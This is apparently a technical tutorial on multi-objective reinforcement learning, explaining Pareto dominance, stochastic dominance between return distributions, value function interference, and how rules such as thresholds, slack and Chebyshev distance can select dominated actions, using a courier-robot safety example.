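In *Deep Sea Treasure*, a standard test problem, a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it finds, and ten policies are on the Pareto front. Learners that used ten different weighted sums found only the two extreme policies, which reach a treasure worth 1 after one step and one worth 124 after 19. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, but the version that chose at random among non-dominated actions eventually found all ten. Choosing without bias probably helped. On another problem, the other two versions favoured some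 parts of the environment so strongly that they stopped updating some estimates.

A dominance filter that doesn't account for earlier steps can let an agent follow a dominated policy, even after the agent has finished learning and the filter's sets are exactly right. Going right is non-dominated in the hall, and walking is non-dominated in the room, but together they earn (9, −2), which the left door dominates. The robot has combined the first step of one good plan with the second step of a different plan.

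The solution is to pick a vector at the start and follow it. Suppose the user chooses (6, 0). Only the right door's set contains it, so the robot goes right. It then subtracts the immediate reward (2, 0) and divides by γ, here 1, to get its next target, (4, 0). In the room, creeping has that vector, so the robot creeps. If the estimates are still rough or the moves have random results, there may be no exact match, and the robot takes the action with the closest vector.

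The robot also has to remember which vector it is following. Feinstein and colleagues give an example with two states, where one action always has cost (1, 0) and the other always has cost (0, 1). From either starting state, an agent can incur only the first kind of cost or only the second. An agent that remembers where it started can incur only the first kind from one start and only the second kind from the other. A policy based only on the current state and time can't do this, because both starts can lead to the same state at the same time, where the two plans require different actions.

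### How the sets grow

Keeping every non-dominated vector can take little computation or be infeasible, depending on the environment. In *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020) consider a task with d steps, each of which earns either (1, 0) or (0, 1). There are 2ᵈ policies, but without discounting, a policy's value depends only on how many times the agent picks each reward, so there are d + 1 different values. With 20 steps, about a million policies share 21 vectors.

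If γ is one half, each reward counts half as much as the one before it, so every sequence of choices gives a different vector. The two entries have the same sum in every vector, so no vector dominates another, and all 1,048,576 are on the front. Mandow and colleagues show that the number of vectors can also grow very large if rewards are unbounded or fractional, or if moves have random results, and that it can be infinite if the task has no fixed length. Random results increase the number because the agent must plan a continuation for each possible next state. If an action can lead to three states with ten vectors each, there are 1,000 combinations before pruning.

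Mandow and colleagues measured this growth on a version of *Deep Sea Treasure* in which the submarine sometimes drifts off course. The front had 56 vectors with the first four columns of the grid, 3,542 with five, and 34,243 with six. Runs on larger grids exceeded the 96-hour limit.

Their remedy is to round every entry to a fixed precision before pruning, so that nearly identical vectors merge. At a precision of 0.02, the six-column problem needed 143 vectors instead of 34,243, with almost the same hypervolume. The full ten-column problem needed 491. But on a different problem, where the agent can move around a grid in loops, the method finished within 12 hours on a grid five cells wide only at a precision of 1.0.

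Rounding can also make a front look better than it is. At a precision of 0.1, the six-column front had a hypervolume of 253.0, slightly more than the exact front's 252.6, which is the most any real set of policies can achieve. The error matters most for small, repeated harms. Suppose an action does 0.004 units of harm at each of 100 steps, and the program rounds to the nearest 0.01. The harm rounds to zero at the last step and again at every earlier step, so the program calculates a total of zero when the true total is 0.4. If the harmful policy also had a slightly better task score, it would appear to dominate a harmless one. A designer could avoid this by using a finer precision for safety or by always rounding harm up.

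### When a mixture dominates

In the hall, each dominating vector came from a single policy. As with the mine owner's three sites, though, a mixture of two policies can dominate a policy that neither of them dominates. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) has a one-step example whose actions include these three:

- A earns (1, 0)
- B earns (0.5, 0.5)
- C earns (0.65, 0.3)

No single action dominates C, because A is worse on the second objective and B is worse on the first. Now suppose the agent picks A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. Its average reward is

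0.35 × (1, 0) + 0.65 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.675, 0.325),

which is better than C on both objectives. Any probability of A between 0.3 and 0.4 would do. With a single reward, mixing could never help like this, because an average can't exceed the best of the values that go into it.

This dominance holds only on average, so it is a better argument against C when a robot's owner cares about the total over thousands of deliveries than when an agent acts only once. If the agent is not allowed to choose by coin toss, C should stay on the list.

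A mixture of policies can itself be dominated. If the courier robot tossed a coin between hurrying and creeping through the right door, it would average (9, −3), which the left door dominates. To avoid this with two objectives, the agent should mix policies that are neighbours on the outer edge of the front. It should also toss the coin once, at the start, and then keep to the chosen policy. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right may run into it if it tosses a coin at every step to choose a side.

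An agent can sometimes get the same benefit from memory, without randomizing. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White in which an agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking (1, 1) is non-dominated among policies that always take the same action. But if γ is 0.9, it is worth (10, 10), while alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) is worth about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating dominates whenever γ is above one half.

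### Finding the exact front

Allowing mixtures also makes the front easier to describe. Roijers and colleagues point out that the agent needs to store only the policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives, because mixtures of these supply the rest of the front. The full Pareto set is necessary only when the agent is not allowed to randomise and the utility function might not be a weighted sum.

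When the environment is known, Li and colleagues use this to find the whole front exactly. If random policies are allowed, the attainable vectors fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Apart from rare coincidences, the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in only one state. The algorithm finds a first corner by combining the objectives into a single reward, with any positive weights, and solving that problem. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that corner's policy in one state, discards the dominated ones, works out which faces at the corner lie on the front, and moves on to the other corners of those faces.

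This greatly reduces the search. A problem with eight states and seven actions has 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours. The algorithm found every face in all tests of this size or smaller. In larger tests with three objectives, the number of corners still grew quickly, roughly as the cube of the number of states times the number of actions.

Li and colleagues define the front by a policy's average performance over a range of starting states. A policy that is undominated from one state may not be on this front because it does badly from others. Computing the front from the state where the action is taken is therefore a safer way to test that action.

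Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find the same geometry when the agent optimizes long-run averages instead of discounted totals. They also prove that the best policy under any strictly monotone utility function mixes no more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two are enough for a task objective and a safety objective.

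The problem is harder when the policy can't randomise. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues prove in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy without memory can reach given scores, even with two objectives, so known exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case. In their proof, chance sends the agent to one of several rooms with unequal probabilities, and in each room it must serve one objective or the other. To hit an exact target for both, it must serve the first objective in a set of rooms whose probabilities add up to exactly the required total. An agent that may randomise can instead serve the first objective with the required probability in every room.

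There are still good reasons to exclude random policies. Delgrange and colleagues note that random behaviour is hard to reproduce and debug, and that a manufacturer wants all copies of a product to have the same design. Their solver approximated the fronts for deterministic policies in models with tens of thousands of states, so the worst case needn't arise in practice. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) gives a method for deterministic policies with memory, which can recover some of the trade-offs that randomness would provide.

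## Testing dominance when outcomes are random

A value vector records an action's average result. When results vary from episode to episode, two people with the same utility function can rank actions differently if one cares about the average result and the other about each episode's result. A dominance test on value vectors is sound for the first person but can reject the second person's best action.

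### Two criteria

Let **R** be the vector of returns from one episode, u the utility function, and E the average over all the ways the episode could go. Then

utility of the average = u(E[**R**])

average utility = E[u(**R**)]

Papers usually call these the scalarised expected returns (SER) and the expected scalarised returns (ESR).

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives a logistics company as an example where the utility of the average fits, because the company makes many deliveries and cares about its mean delivery time and fuel use. Average utility fits the paper's example of a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own outcome and not the mean over all patients. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of a power plant that has to limit its pollution.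 If the limit applies to the whole year, clean days can make up for dirty ones, so the utility of the average fits. If the city fines the plant for each day over the limit, average utility fits.

The choice of criterion depends on whether good episodes compensate for bad ones. Repetition alone isn't enough to decide it, because the plant runs every day in both cases. A hospital may give the same treatment to thousands of people, but one patient's recovery doesn't make up for another's side effects.

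The two criteria agree when every action's outcome is certain or when u is a weighted sum. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that if u is concave, as it is under diminishing returns, average utility never exceeds the utility of the average. They add that a policy can maximize the utility of the average and still have an average utility of zero.

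*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. Treatment A yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, so it is never both effective and comfortable. Treatment B always yields (0.45, 0.45). A's average scores of (0.5, 0.5) strictly dominate B's, but A's average utility is 0 and B's is 0.2025. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one policy collects 50% more than another on both objectives on average but has zero utility in every episode.

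The earlier proof that a dominating vector has higher utility also applies to average vectors. It then shows that the dominating action's average vector has higher utility, but not that the action has higher average utility, because A's average vector, (0.5, 0.5), is not an outcome that A can produce.

### A better action with a dominated average

Vamplew and colleagues' main example has three objectives, the last two of which are always negative. We can read them as a task score and two kinds of harm. The utility function is

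u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ − x₂x₃.

| Action | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, half the time | (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| 1, half the time | (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| 1, average vector | (7, −3, −3) | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| 2, always | (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |

This function is strictly monotone on these values. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 2. Raising x₂ by a small amount h adds −hx₃, which is positive because x₃ is negative. Similarly, raising x₃ by h adds −hx₂, which is positive because x₂ is negative.

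Action 2's vector dominates action 1's average because it is better on the task and equal on both harms, so a test on averages rejects action 1. The rejection is correct under the utility of the average, which is 5 for action 1 and 7 for action 2, but it is a mistake under average utility, because action 1's utility is 9 in every episode.

Under the product, one large harm and one small one are preferable to two moderate harms. Action 1 always produces one large harm and one small one, but its average outcome is two moderate harms, a pair that never occurs.

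This preference may seem odd, but Vamplew and colleagues say that they are only testing whether a learner optimises the utility it is given, and that any non-linear utility could cause the problem. The averages test also fails in the treatment example, where the patient has a more familiar preference for balance. It wrongly rejects the certain option in that example and the random option in this one, so a general rule for or against predictable actions would not fix it.

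### What a learner does with the averages

Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference. The learner's averaged vectors don't contain enough information to identify the best action. They tested for it with a version of Q-learning that stores one vector per action and applies u to those vectors. They varied the initial amount of random exploration and the learning rate, which is the fraction of the distance that a stored vector moves towards each new result. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each setting, with exploration fading to zero by the end of each trial.

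At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the learner preferring action 2, the worse action. A little algebra shows why. The stored vector for action 1 soon lies on the line between its two outcomes, at (7, −5 + 4x, −1 − 4x) for some x between 0 and 1, where its utility is

u = 9 − 16x + 16x².

This is above 7 only if x is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. A learner that averages over many results has an x near the middle, where u is about 5. With a very high learning rate, each new result moves the vector almost all the way to one end. Learners with such rates found the better action only because their estimates depended almost entirely on the latest result. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such high rates would work on more complex random problems.

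### The same error without a random environment

The environment in the second experiment has no randomness. From state A, the agent can go to B or C. In B it chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and in C between (8, −3, −3) and (0, −5, −5). The best plan is to go to B and take either action, which gives a utility of 9. Going to C gives at most 7.

The two actions in B have equal utility, and Q-learning usually breaks such ties at random. The stored vector for going to B then moves towards (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so the agent goes to C instead. This couldn't happen with a single reward, but two vectors can have the same utility and very different entries.

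With random tie-breaking, the agent settled on the inferior plan in most trials for a large share of the settings. The problem was worst at intermediate learning rates, because a single switch between the two actions in B could move the stored vector to the middle of the line. With more exploration, the problem occurred across a wider range of learning rates.

Vamplew and colleagues then made the agent break ties in a fixed way. When it always took the lower-numbered action, it chose the inferior plan in 1,493 fewer trials than with random tie-breaking, a drop equal to almost 30% of all trials. The lower-numbered action in A is the correct one, which might have helped, so they also tested the opposite rule. That rule still gave 1,385 fewer errors than random tie-breaking, so most of the improvement came from breaking ties consistently.

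Fixed tie-breaking didn't remove the problem, and under some settings every trial still failed. Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the agent's ranking of the two actions in B kept changing while its estimates were settling. To test this, they lowered the task reward of one of the actions by 0.0001 and went back to random tie-breaking. The agent then found the best plan in almost all trials at every setting, and in all of them when the reduction was larger. The change doesn't affect the choice between 9 in B and 7 in C, so it must have helped by making the agent's behaviour in B more consistent.

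A program that stores a set of vectors per action, as Pareto Q-learning does, would avoid the second error. It would store (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) separately, as the results of different ways to continue after going to B, and (8, −3, −3) dominates neither. It would still make the first error, because there a single action has two possible results and the program stores only their average.

These are very small problems with one utility function, so they show that interference can happen, not how often it does. Vamplew and colleagues expect it to be worse in learners that use neural networks, whose preferred actions are known to change very often during training, but they didn't test this. (Their paper also examines learners that overestimate values, which is a separate source of error.)

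### Learning average utility directly

If the utility function is known, an agent can avoid interference by learning average utility itself. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this by including the running total of rewards in the state. If **z**ₜ is the discounted total before step t, the agent receives a single reward at that step of

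γ⁻ᵗ [u(**z**ₜ₊₁) − u(**z**ₜ)].

Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, which cancels the first factor. Summing over an episode cancels the intermediate terms too, leaving u(final total) − u(**0**). The agent can't change u(**0**), so any standard learning algorithm can maximise average utility by maximising the ordinary expected return.

The running total is necessary because the best continuation can depend on what the agent has already earned, as it did for the user who cared only about the smaller of two totals. It can also depend on the number of steps left, so Peng and colleagues define the best achievable value as a function of the state, the running total and the steps left. They round the totals to a grid to keep the calculation manageable.

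These methods need a utility function before learning starts, and a dominance test is most useful when nobody has one.

### Dominance between distributions

If we care about average utility but don't know the utility function, we have to compare whole distributions. With one objective, a standard way to do this is first-order stochastic dominance. X dominates Y if, for every score z, X is at least as likely as Y to score above z. Every monotone utility function then gives X at least as high an average utility as Y.

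There are several ways to extend this to more objectives, and they are not equivalent.

Cai and colleagues say that X dominates Y if their outcome distributions differ and every monotone utility function, including those that are flat in places, gives X at least as high an average utility. Equivalently, we can pair their outcomes, splitting probabilities where necessary, so that X's outcome in each pair is at least as good as Y's on every objective. The proof for non-random outcomes then applies within each pair, and averaging over the pairs shows that X's average utility is at least as high as Y's. It is strictly higher if the utility function is strictly monotone, because the distributions differ and so the two outcomes must differ in some pairs.

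The pairing fails in the three-objective example because action 2's outcome (8, −3, −3) is worse than each outcome of action 1 on one of the harms, so the test does not reject action 1.

Hayes and colleagues instead compare cumulative probabilities. For any vector **v**, let F(**v**) be the chance that an action's outcome is at or below **v** on every objective. Action X dominates action Y if X's F is never higher than Y's and is lower for at least one **v**. Röpke and colleagues also require X's distribution to be strictly better on at least one objective taken alone.

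Comparing cumulative probabilities is convenient, but with two objectives the theorems behind it need an extra condition on the utility function:

∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0.

This means that a gain on one objective is worth no more when the other objective is high. Weighted sums satisfy this condition because the derivative is zero. The patient's product violates it because comfort is worth more to that patient if the treatment works.

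A third treatment shows why the condition matters. Suppose C yields (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal chance, so the patient gets both benefits or neither. The chance of getting neither is zero for A and one half for C, and A's cumulative probability is no higher than C's at any other vector. Hayes and colleagues' comparison therefore rejects C. But this patient's average utility is 0.5 under C and 0 under A. Hayes and colleagues describe their comparison as valid for all monotone utility functions. This example contradicts that claim, although their theorem for two objectives does include the condition.

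Röpke and colleagues' relation keeps C here, because A and C have the same distribution on each objective separately. If A's outcomes improved slightly, to (1.1, 0) or (0.1, 1), their relation would also reject C, although the patient would still get only 0.05 from A. Pairing keeps C in both cases, because neither outcome of A is at least as good as (1, 1) on both objectives.

| Relation | X dominates Y if | Utility functions it covers |
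|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | outcomes can be paired so that X's is never worse on any objective, and the distributions differ | all monotone functions |
| Hayes and colleagues | X's cumulative probability is never higher and sometimes lower | monotone functions that meet the extra condition |
| Röpke and colleagues | as above, and X is strictly better on some objective taken alone | strictly monotone functions that meet the extra condition |

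If the designer knows only that higher values of each objective are better, Cai and colleagues' relation is the safe choice. The other two relations can reject more actions, but they require the designer to know something about how the objectives interact.

Under both Cai et al.'s and Röpke et al.'s relations, if one distribution dominates another, its average also dominates the other's average. Switching from the averages test to either of these tests therefore never rejects an action that would have been kept, and it may keep more.

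### Pruning distributions

Hayes and colleagues' learner handles one-step problems. It counts how often each option has produced each outcome, turns the counts into cumulative probabilities, and discards the dominated options. It gives a bonus to options it has tried less often so that it doesn't discard them too early.

The learner was tested on five invented vaccines with random ratings from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. It correctly kept two. The first averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, and the second averages 3.7 and 1.85, so a test on averages would have rejected the second. But the first has a one-in-five chance of a safety rating of 1, while the second never scores below 2 on safety. A traveller who mainly fears severe side effects could therefore reasonably choose the second. The learner needed about 120,000 simulated vaccinations, a large number for five options,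 to identify the two reliably.

For longer tasks, Röpke and colleagues modify Pareto Q-learning to store sets of distributions instead of sets of vectors. The algorithm prunes these sets as before, but with their relation in place of ordinary dominance. Each stored distribution has finitely many outcomes, so the algorithm only has to compare cumulative probabilities at finitely many points.

They also give a stronger procedure that uses linear programming to look for a mixture of other distributions that dominates the one under test, Z. A coin toss between two policies has an expected utility equal to the average of theirs, so it can't beat the better of the two. If a mixture dominates Z, everyone whose utility function meets the conditions therefore prefers at least one policy in the mixture to Z, and the agent can drop Z without tossing the coin. By contrast, a mixture that dominates only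 on its average vector helps only if the agent is willing to mix.

Röpke and colleagues measured the surviving sets on randomly generated problems with two objectives, using five problems of each size.

| Problem | Survivors | Also survive the mixture test | Also on the Pareto front of averages | Mean learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 81 seconds |
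| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 1.8 hours |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 17 hours |

On the largest problems, a test on averages would have rejected about 97% of the policies that survived the distribution test. Even the mixture test left more than 300 policies, far too many for a person to read through. The program also merged similar distributions when a set grew past a fixed limit, so the exact sets may be larger. Random problems have little structure, and Röpke and colleagues expect realistic ones to have more.

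Instead of building the full set, Cai and colleagues generate 20 varied utility functions and train one policy for each, using the reward described above. The functions are small neural networks whose output can only increase as the returns increase. A policy that actually maximises average utility under a strictly monotone function can't be dominated under their relation, so no pruning is necessary. On five benchmark tasks, they drew 100 random sets of minimum requirements on the returns and measured how likely the best of the 20 policies was to meet them. On a simulated hopping robot, the average probability was 0.76, against 0.47 for the best of four earlier methods. Their method was also best on three other tasks and tied for best on the fifth. However, 20 policies may not include the one that a particular user wants.

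### Rare disasters behind a good average

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a harm cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 100.

Trained agents show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards, again with a budget of 25. On one task, the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139. Across the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the worst-tenth cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those combinations also exceeded the budget on average, so CPO was the only case in which the problem didn't show in the mean.

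Suppose a steadier policy has the same task score as the erratic one in their example but has a cost of 11 in every episode. The erratic policy dominates it on average (−10 versus −11), so a test that compares averages rejects the steady policy, even though it never causes a disaster. A test that compares distributions keeps both, because the erratic policy is more likely to have a cost below 5 and the steady one is more likely to have a cost below 50.

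The distribution test can also be too lenient. If the steady policy causes 9 units of harm instead of 11, it is better on average and far better in the worst tenth of episodes, and the averages test rejects the erratic policy. The distribution test does not, because some monotone utility function depends only on whether an episode has any harm, and the erratic policy has more harm-free episodes. Few people would want a safety rule to accommodate that preference.

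One remedy is to add the worst-tenth score as another safety objective. The erratic policy then scores (−10, −100) on safety. A policy that always scores −9 gets (−9, −9) and dominates the erratic one, while a policy that always scores −11 gets (−11, −11) and is incomparable with the erratic one. Both results seem right. But the worst-tenth score isn't a sum of rewards over steps, so the agent can't compute it with the set equations for ordinary returns and has to estimate it from complete episodes.

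Another approach compares a policy's harm distribution with that of a reference policy. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to train a language model, in place of Safe RLHF's limit on average harm. They sort each policy's harm scores from lowest to highest, pair them by rank, and add up the gaps wherever the new model's score is lower than the reference's. Training has to keep this total above a set amount, and the designer can give extra weight to the most harmful responses. The requirement encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it, because a large improvement in one part of the distribution can satisfy it while another part gets worse.

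The gains over Safe RLHF were modest. The harm model used in training classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% for the version that weighted only the worst responses and 88% to 96% for the other versions. The 97% version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On a separate set of adversarial requests, another language model rated it less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest.

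All of these methods estimate distributions from samples, so they can easily miss rare disasters. If a policy causes a disaster in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 100 episodes will include none. The policy will then look harmless in the test, and it may appear to dominate an alternative that is actually harmless.

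## Decision rules that can choose a dominated action

Many decision rules ignore part of the value vector, so an agent that follows one may take a dominated action even when it knows every value exactly. (Errors in the estimates are a separate problem.) Suppose the courier robot's shortcut, c, is closed. The robot can still walk around the furniture (a), take the route that knocks over the vase (b), or creep (d). The task score comes first in each vector:

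a = (10, 0), b = (10, −4), d = (7, 0).

Action a dominates both of the others, but several common rules allow them anyway.

### Weighted sums and strict priorities

A weighted sum gives a value vector **u** the score w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. In the earlier example, a scores higher than b and d whenever both weights are positive. With zero weight on safety, a and b tie at 10. This is the case for an agent with a single task reward, because it gives zero weight to everything its designer left out. With zero weight on the task, a and d tie at 0. But if no weight is negative and at least one is positive, an action that is worse than another on every objective can't get the highest score.

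A strict priority order chooses between two actions using the highest-priority objective on which they differ, so it never picks a dominated action. It picks action a from the menu whichever objective is ranked first.

Learning programs usually add a tolerance when they compare actions, because two estimated values are almost never exactly equal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that keeps every action within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective, then every remaining action within τ of the best on the second, and so on. It picks at random from the actions left. Because the tolerance also applies to the last objective, the agent can pick an action that is slightly worse than another on every objective. With τ = 0.1, for example, it may pick an action with values (9.95, −0.05) when one with values (10,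 0) is available.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns the exact priority order if τ is smaller than every gap between two actions' values and certain other conditions hold. They concede that a designer generally can't know in advance how small τ must be. For any larger τ, the eventual loss on each of the first two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 10 when τ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

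### Thresholds and harm limits

Thresholded lexicographic ordering treats all scores above a threshold as equal. It goes back to *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), where Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári had in mind problems in which a further criterion can choose among several optimal solutions. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines it formally. Every objective except the last has a threshold τᵢ. The rule leaves the last score unchanged, replaces each other score uᵢ with min(uᵢ, τᵢ), and compares the results in strict priority order.

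Suppose safety comes first, with a threshold of −4.

| Action | Safety | Clipped safety | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −4 | 10 |
| b | −4 | −4 | 10 |
| d | 0 | −4 | 7 |

All three actions count as equally safe, and a and b then tie on the task, so the agent may take b and break a vase. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) repeat the common standard that disturbing the environment is generally bad unless the task requires it. The task doesn't require breaking the vase, since a earns the same 10.

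Sometimes the decision-maker is indifferent to improvements beyond the threshold, but someone else still cares about them. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) describes a driver whose employer refunds road tolls up to a fixed budget. The driver wants the most enjoyable trip and has no reason to spend less than the budget. If two equally enjoyable trips cost $50 and $80 in tolls, the driver may pick either, so the employer may pay $30 more than necessary.

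A harm limit is a constraint under which the agent maximises the task score among actions whose safety score is at least −4. It produces the same tie between a and b as the thresholded rule, but the two rules differ when no action meets the limit. If the only options were (10, −6) and (12, −9), the constrained problem would have no solution, whereas the thresholded rule would take the less harmful option, (10, −6). With several limits, Tercan and Prabhu suggest solving a thresholded problem as a series of constrained ones, adding limits in order of importance until the agent can't meet them all.

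In a longer task, the agent has to apply the limit to the whole episode. If a robot has already done 3 units of harm and compares only its future harm with a limit of 4, it could finish with a total of 7. Tercan and Prabhu report that thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the usual learning method for thresholds, fails when the agent receives rewards for the thresholded objective before the episode ends, because it ignores rewards already received.

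### Slack

A threshold sets the minimum acceptable result, whereas slack limits how far a result may fall short of the best available. Tercan and Prabhu compare a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with slack that allows a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest possible one.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced slack because a strict order was too rigid. An agent following one would give up even a large saving in cost to avoid a minimal risk. In their example, a semi-autonomous car with a tired driver gives first priority to roads where it can drive itself, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the car can drive itself more often.

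Let Aᵢ be the set of actions still under consideration at objective i. The next set is

Aᵢ₊₁ = { x in Aᵢ : (best Qᵢ in Aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x) ≤ ηᵢ }

where ηᵢ is the slack allowed in a single decision. At the last objective, the agent takes the best remaining action.

With the task first and a slack of 3, the robot keeps all three actions because each scores at least 7. Actions a and d tie at zero on safety, so the robot may creep, losing 3 units of task value without avoiding any harm.

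A task threshold of 7 would have the same effect on this set of actions. But if the shortcut c, worth (12, −1), became available again, the best task score would rise to 12. A slack of 3 would then exclude every action scoring below 9 on the task, including d, while the threshold would still allow d.

Slack can also add up over many decisions. An agent that gives up η at every step may lose η + γη + γ²η + …, or η/(1 − γ) in total. To limit the total loss to at most δ, Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ. If δ is 3 and γ is 0.9, the agent may give up only 0.3 at each decision. Tercan and Prabhu object that this slack is generally too small to express what users want.

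### Why a dominated action can only tie

Under strict priorities, thresholds, harm limits and slack, the agent discards every action that scores below a cut-off at each objective except the last. At the last objective, it takes a remaining action with the highest score. Under strict priority, the cut-off is the best score among the remaining actions. Under a slack rule, it is that score minus the slack. Under a thresholded ordering, it is the threshold, or the best remaining score if no action reaches the threshold. Under a harm limit, it is the limit.

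Suppose **u** dominates **v** and both are available. Since **u** is at least as high on every objective, it passes every cut-off that **v** passes. If the agent chooses **v**, then **u** was also in the final comparison, and the last score of **v** was at least as high as that of **u**. Dominance doesn't allow it to be higher, so the two scores are equal and the agent could also have chosen **u**.

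With correct values, these rules can therefore rank a dominated action equal to the action that dominates it, but not above it. They also never choose an action that is worse on every objective, because it would lose the last comparison. The rule of Skalse and colleagues can choose such an action, but only because its tolerance also applies to the last objective.

Exact ties happen often enough to matter because many side effects have nothing to do with the task. Breaking the vase leaves the delivery time unchanged, and many actions do exactly zero harm. Ties would be rare if the values were arbitrary numbers.

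### Chebyshev distance

Chebyshev distance (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far an action falls short of a reference point **z**, usually a point better than anything the agent can attain. The agent takes the action with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ − uᵢ|,

which is the largest weighted gap on any objective. Let both weights be 1 and **z** be (20, 1). Action a has gaps of 10 and 1, b has gaps of 10 and 5, and d has gaps of 13 and 1. The largest gaps are 10, 10 and 13, so a and b tie. The rule ignores b's extra harm because both actions have a bigger gap on the task.

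The version described earlier, which adds a small penalty for the sum of the gaps, breaks this tie. If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum, a scores 10.11 and b scores 10.15. Lower scores are better, so a ranks above b. *Divide and Conquer* includes such a penalty to break ties like this one.

A reference point that is too low does more damage. If the designer underestimates the robot and sets **z** at (7, −1), action a has gaps of 3 and 1, b has gaps of 3 and 3, and d has gaps of 0 and 1. The formula counts a's extra 3 units of task value as an error, so d wins outright and the robot creeps. Even an action that is worse than a on every objective can win. If **z** is (9, −1), an action that scores exactly (9, −1) has a distance of zero and beats a, whose distance is 1.

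Removing the absolute value signs prevents this, since exceeding the reference point then lowers the gap. With **z** at (7, −1), the largest signed gaps are −1 for a, 3 for b and 0 for d, so the rule chooses a. A dominated action can still tie for the smallest value, but it can't be the only action with that value.

Another solution is to choose a reference point that no policy can reach. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) sets it slightly beyond the best attainable value on each objective, which requires optimising each objective separately beforehand. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* learns those best values during training, with an auxiliary policy for each objective. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), the choice of point strongly affects the results, and some methods move it during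 the search.

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest seen so far, and puts the reference point above 1. It also replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)/μ).

Every objective with a positive weight now affects the total, so a dominated action can't tie exactly with the action that dominates it. On the raw courier scores, with **z** at (20, 1) and μ = 1, action a gets 10.0001 and b gets 10.0067. But as μ shrinks, the formula approaches the ordinary maximum. At μ = 0.1 the scores differ by about 2 × 10⁻²³, so standard computer arithmetic would treat them as equal.

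### Removing dominated actions first

| Rule | Setting | Actions it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | both weights positive | a |
| Weighted sum | zero weight on safety | a or b |
| Weighted sum | zero weight on the task | a or d |
| Strict priority | either order | a |
| Thresholded ordering | safety first, threshold −4 | a or b |
| Harm limit | safety at least −4 | a or b |
| Slack | task first, slack 3 | a or d |
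| Chebyshev distance | reference point (20, 1) | a or b |
| Chebyshev distance | reference point (7, −1) | d |

A dominance filter would change every entry in the last column to a. It compares each action with the others before applying the rule:

```
filter(menu):
    kept = empty list
    for each x in menu:
        if no y in menu dominates x:
            add x to kept
    return kept

choose(menu, rule):
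    return rule(filter(menu))
```

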